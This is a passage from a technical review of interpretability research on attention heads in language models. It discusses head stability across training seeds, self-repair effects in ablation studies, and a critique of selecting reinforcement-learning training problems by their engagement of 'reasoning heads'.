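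These sets contain only a few heads, so the index is coarse. In OLMo, the difference comes entirely from heads that joined later. But the largest changes are much too big to be noise around the threshold. In OLMoE, L7H15 fell from 165 times the baseline to 3 times, and L6H1 fell from 156 times to 1.

Xu also zeroed heads in the final models and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers.

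| Heads set to zero | Main target of attention at the end | Change in induction accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three former induction heads | First token of the text | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, L10H2, a former induction head | First token of the text | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, L6H1, a former induction head | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, L3H15, never an induction head | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.2 |

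The models get only about 4% to 5% of these artificial sequences right, so a three-point drop removes most of their accuracy. The heads that moved their attention to the first token no longer mattered for induction. L6H1 still mattered, because finding the earlier copy of A is part of the same process. This second outcome occurred in only one model, and each model comes from a single training run.

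L6H1 makes it harder to count new heads as well as lost ones. A head that first passes a test for a role after reinforcement learning may already have been helping with another step of the same computation.

### Other random seeds

Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, since reordering the heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. If developers train the same architecture from two random seeds, there is no reason to expect L4H6 to have the same role in both models. Researchers can instead ask whether a head with a given role appears, in which layer, and when during training.

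*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion to the induction study, reports that each of six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model had its own set of heads for a retrieval task. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size. Strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes, but its location was less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only attention, so these heads may differ in their effect on the output.

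Mistakes can also recur across seeds. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) examined 15 training runs and found that accuracy on IOI fell below chance before it recovered. During this dip, a linear probe on Pythia-160M could tell with 99% accuracy that a name was a repeat, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. Replacing the repeated name with a new one reduced the model's bias towards the wrong answer during the dip, but harmed its performance after the recovery. Information about the repeat was therefore present in both periods, but it misled the model during the dip and helped it afterwards, apparently because the S-inhibition heads had not yet developed during the dip.

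The largest comparison of seeds is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They covered 26 small GPT-style architectures, with 50 training runs for most of them and 5 for the 12-layer ones. For each head $h$ in one run $m$, they found the head in the same layer of another run $n$ with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged over the runs:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\,\overline{\cos}\left(A^m_h,A^n_j\right)$$

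$A$ is a head's matrix of attention weights, the bar denotes an average over prompts, and $N$ is the number of runs. In one 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so they may be even lower on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights slightly at every step, made heads in the deeper models more stable.

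Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads also differ most from one another within a single model. This may partly explain the low scores in those layers, because a close match is harder to find even if the second run has learned much the same thing. Their score also ignores what a head writes to the residual stream. They report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but their measure of its stability disregards rotations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

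Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model whose heads already have roles, so two runs from the same model should resemble each other more than two pretraining runs do. Variation between seeds is a bigger problem when applying a result to a different model.

One result in *The Thinking Leakage* seems to contradict this. Head L18H19 had the largest patching effect in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, among the 864 of 1,152 heads tested in each model. If the numbering in the two models were unrelated, there would be about a 0.1% chance of the same tested head ranking first in both. But the two models may share some ancestry, for example if the developers built one from the weights of the other, and then the match would be little evidence about models trained independently.

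### Why a harmful ablation does not identify a reasoning head

Other components can take over when a researcher ablates a head, an effect known as self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found heads that normally make the model less likely to predict the right name, but have less of this effect when the name movers are removed. They think self-repair may also help keep performance steady as heads change during training, though they did not test this.

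The final normalisation can partly compensate for a removed head, even without backup heads. Suppose one head contributes 2 to the logit of the right answer and the other components contribute 4. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream from length 10 to length 8, the normalisation scales up what is left by 10/8, and the other components now contribute 5. The logit falls from 6 to 5, a drop of half the head's contribution.

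The damage from an ablation is therefore the head's contribution minus whatever the rest of the model restores, which distorts comparisons across training. Suppose a head always contributes 3, and the other components restore 2.5 of it before reinforcement learning and 0.5 afterwards. The measured damage rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the head seems to have become more important even though its contribution hasn't changed.

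Self-repair also skews rankings towards the wrong heads. A head that takes part in reasoning but has a backup will score lower than an irreplaceable head that every kind of text depends on. *CircuitLens* removed L0H3 from its list of reasoning-sensitive heads, although it scored 4.8 times as high as the runner-up, because ablating it also greatly raised the loss on easy sums.

A head can also have several functions, and setting its output to zero removes all of them. If one head both carries numbers into a calculation and helps format the final answer, ablating it could lower the score without affecting the calculation. *CircuitLens* zeroed 46 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.20% to 0.23%. Much of the drop came from a general breakdown in writing mathematics, because the grader could not find an answer in 73% to 88% of the outputs.

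The same ablation lowered the scores of two GRPO-trained versions of the model by 84 and 86 points. *CircuitLens* concludes from the similar drops that GRPO used an existing pathway and did not build a new one. But all three models ended up near zero, the lowest possible score, so the test would have given almost the same result even if GRPO had added something new to these heads.

### Heads, subgraphs and algorithms as explanations

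To explain what training changed, a unit of explanation should have the same role on different inputs, let us predict the results of untried interventions, and transfer to another checkpoint or model. Trott divides transfer into five kinds of correspondence. Two circuits may match in function, in when they develop, in their position in the network, in how they connect to other components, or in the region of weight space they occupy. Trott considers only the match in function strictly necessary.

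| Unit | Same role on other inputs | Predicts new interventions | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual head | Not always: some heads in logic puzzles read facts, rules and conditions | Poorly from an importance score alone | Between nearby checkpoints, but not by number between independently trained models |
| Extracted subgraph | Can change with the wording of the prompt | Predicts that the subgraph will work with the rest ablated | Between models with the same ancestry |
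| Algorithm | Yes for IOI, unknown for competition mathematics | Yes, if it gives each step a precise role | Across checkpoints and sizes for IOI |

A head's importance score does not always predict whether changing that head will raise or lower performance. Park and colleagues found that strengthening or weakening the same GRPO heads lowered the AIME'24 score and raised the MATH score. Identifying an important head explains more when researchers can also describe what it reads and writes.

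A circuit transfers well between two models when one is derived from the other. LLaMA-7B's circuit for tracking objects, for example, retained most of the full models' accuracy when researchers tested it in models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. But researchers cannot copy a list of heads into a model with a different number of layers, and Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits.

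The algorithm is the best of the three candidates for comparing models, provided it is described specifically enough that an experiment could disprove it. "Find the relevant number and use it" would describe nearly any set of heads. Prakash and colleagues made a more specific claim, that certain heads pass on the position of an object in a list, and their patching experiment supported it.

An algorithm also doesn't specify which heads to intervene on, so Tigges and colleagues had to find them again at every checkpoint. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, the main problem is that Park and colleagues, Rojas Nunez and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe an algorithm precisely enough to test in this way. The first two groups identify heads, and the third scores connections.

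### Choosing training problems by their effect on reasoning heads

Even an incomplete explanation could be useful in practice. *CircuitLens* tests whether heads that matter for hard problems can help to choose better training data for reinforcement learning. The method has four steps:

1. Zero each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measure how much the loss rises on hard problems ($\Delta_r$) and on easy sums ($\Delta_t$).
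2. Score each head as $\Delta_r-0.5\,\Delta_t$ and keep those that rank highly with three different samples of problems. After the removal of L0H3, this leaves 46 heads.
3. Run the model once on each of 17,186 candidate training problems. Take the largest output that each of the 46 heads produces, average these values, and correct for the length of the problem. The result is the problem's engagement score.
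4. Train with GRPO on the tenth of the problems with the highest, middle or lowest scores.

Step 2 only partly removes general-purpose heads. A head that raises both losses by 4 scores 2, so it ranks above a head that raises only the loss on hard problems, by 1.5, and scores 1.5. Subtracting all of $\Delta_t$ instead changes the list moderately, with a Jaccard index of 0.69 between the two versions.

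The table shows average accuracy in percent. LIMR is a set of problems that other researchers selected from a different pool, based on how rewards changed during an earlier training run.

| Training problems | Runs | GSM8K | Minerva | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest engagement | 5 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 68.6 | 14.9 |
| Middle engagement | 5 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 37.9 | 68.5 | 17.1 |
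| Highest engagement | 5 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 69.2 | 16.6 |
| Random problems | 5 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 36.8 | 69.1 | 16.5 |
| Highest engagement of 46 random heads | 3 | 85.7 | 20.5 | 37.2 | 69.7 | 15.8 |
| LIMR | 3 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 70.9 | 15.4 |

On three of the five benchmarks, training on the problems that engaged the reasoning heads least gave higher scores than training on random problems. The gains were 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva and 1.6 on OlympiadBench. Scores were slightly lower on the other two.

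About half or more of each gain comes from a single seed. Without that seed, the average gains are about 1.0, 1.8 and 1.0 points. The low-engagement problems did better in 13 of the 15 combinations of seed and benchmark, but five seeds are too few to measure such small gains precisely.

It is also unclear whether the choice of heads matters. Selecting high-engagement problems with 46 random heads worked about as well as selecting them with the reasoning-sensitive heads, and on GSM8K it came within 0.2 points of the best result. *CircuitLens* points out that the random-head results varied more between seeds, but so did the results for the low-engagement problems, and both did best on MATH-500 with the same seed. The study did not train on the problems that engage random heads least, which would be the direct control for its main result.

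Simpler signals gave mixed results. *CircuitLens* reports that on the three benchmarks where its low-engagement problems helped, they beat both the easiest problems and the hardest ones the model could sometimes solve. Scoring engagement took one forward pass per problem, while estimating difficulty took 65,912 generated answers. But on GSM8K, the choice of problem pool mattered at least as much as the selection method. Random problems from LIMR's pool of olympiad questions gave 86.8%, higher than any selection in the table, and choosing from that pool by engagement gave no improvement.

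The best direction for selection also seemed to reverse in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where training on high-engagement problems gave an average of 77.5% on GSM8K, against 76.4% for random problems. The whole advantage came from one of the three seeds, which scored 82.4%. In the other two, high-engagement problems averaged 75.0% and random problems 76.8%.
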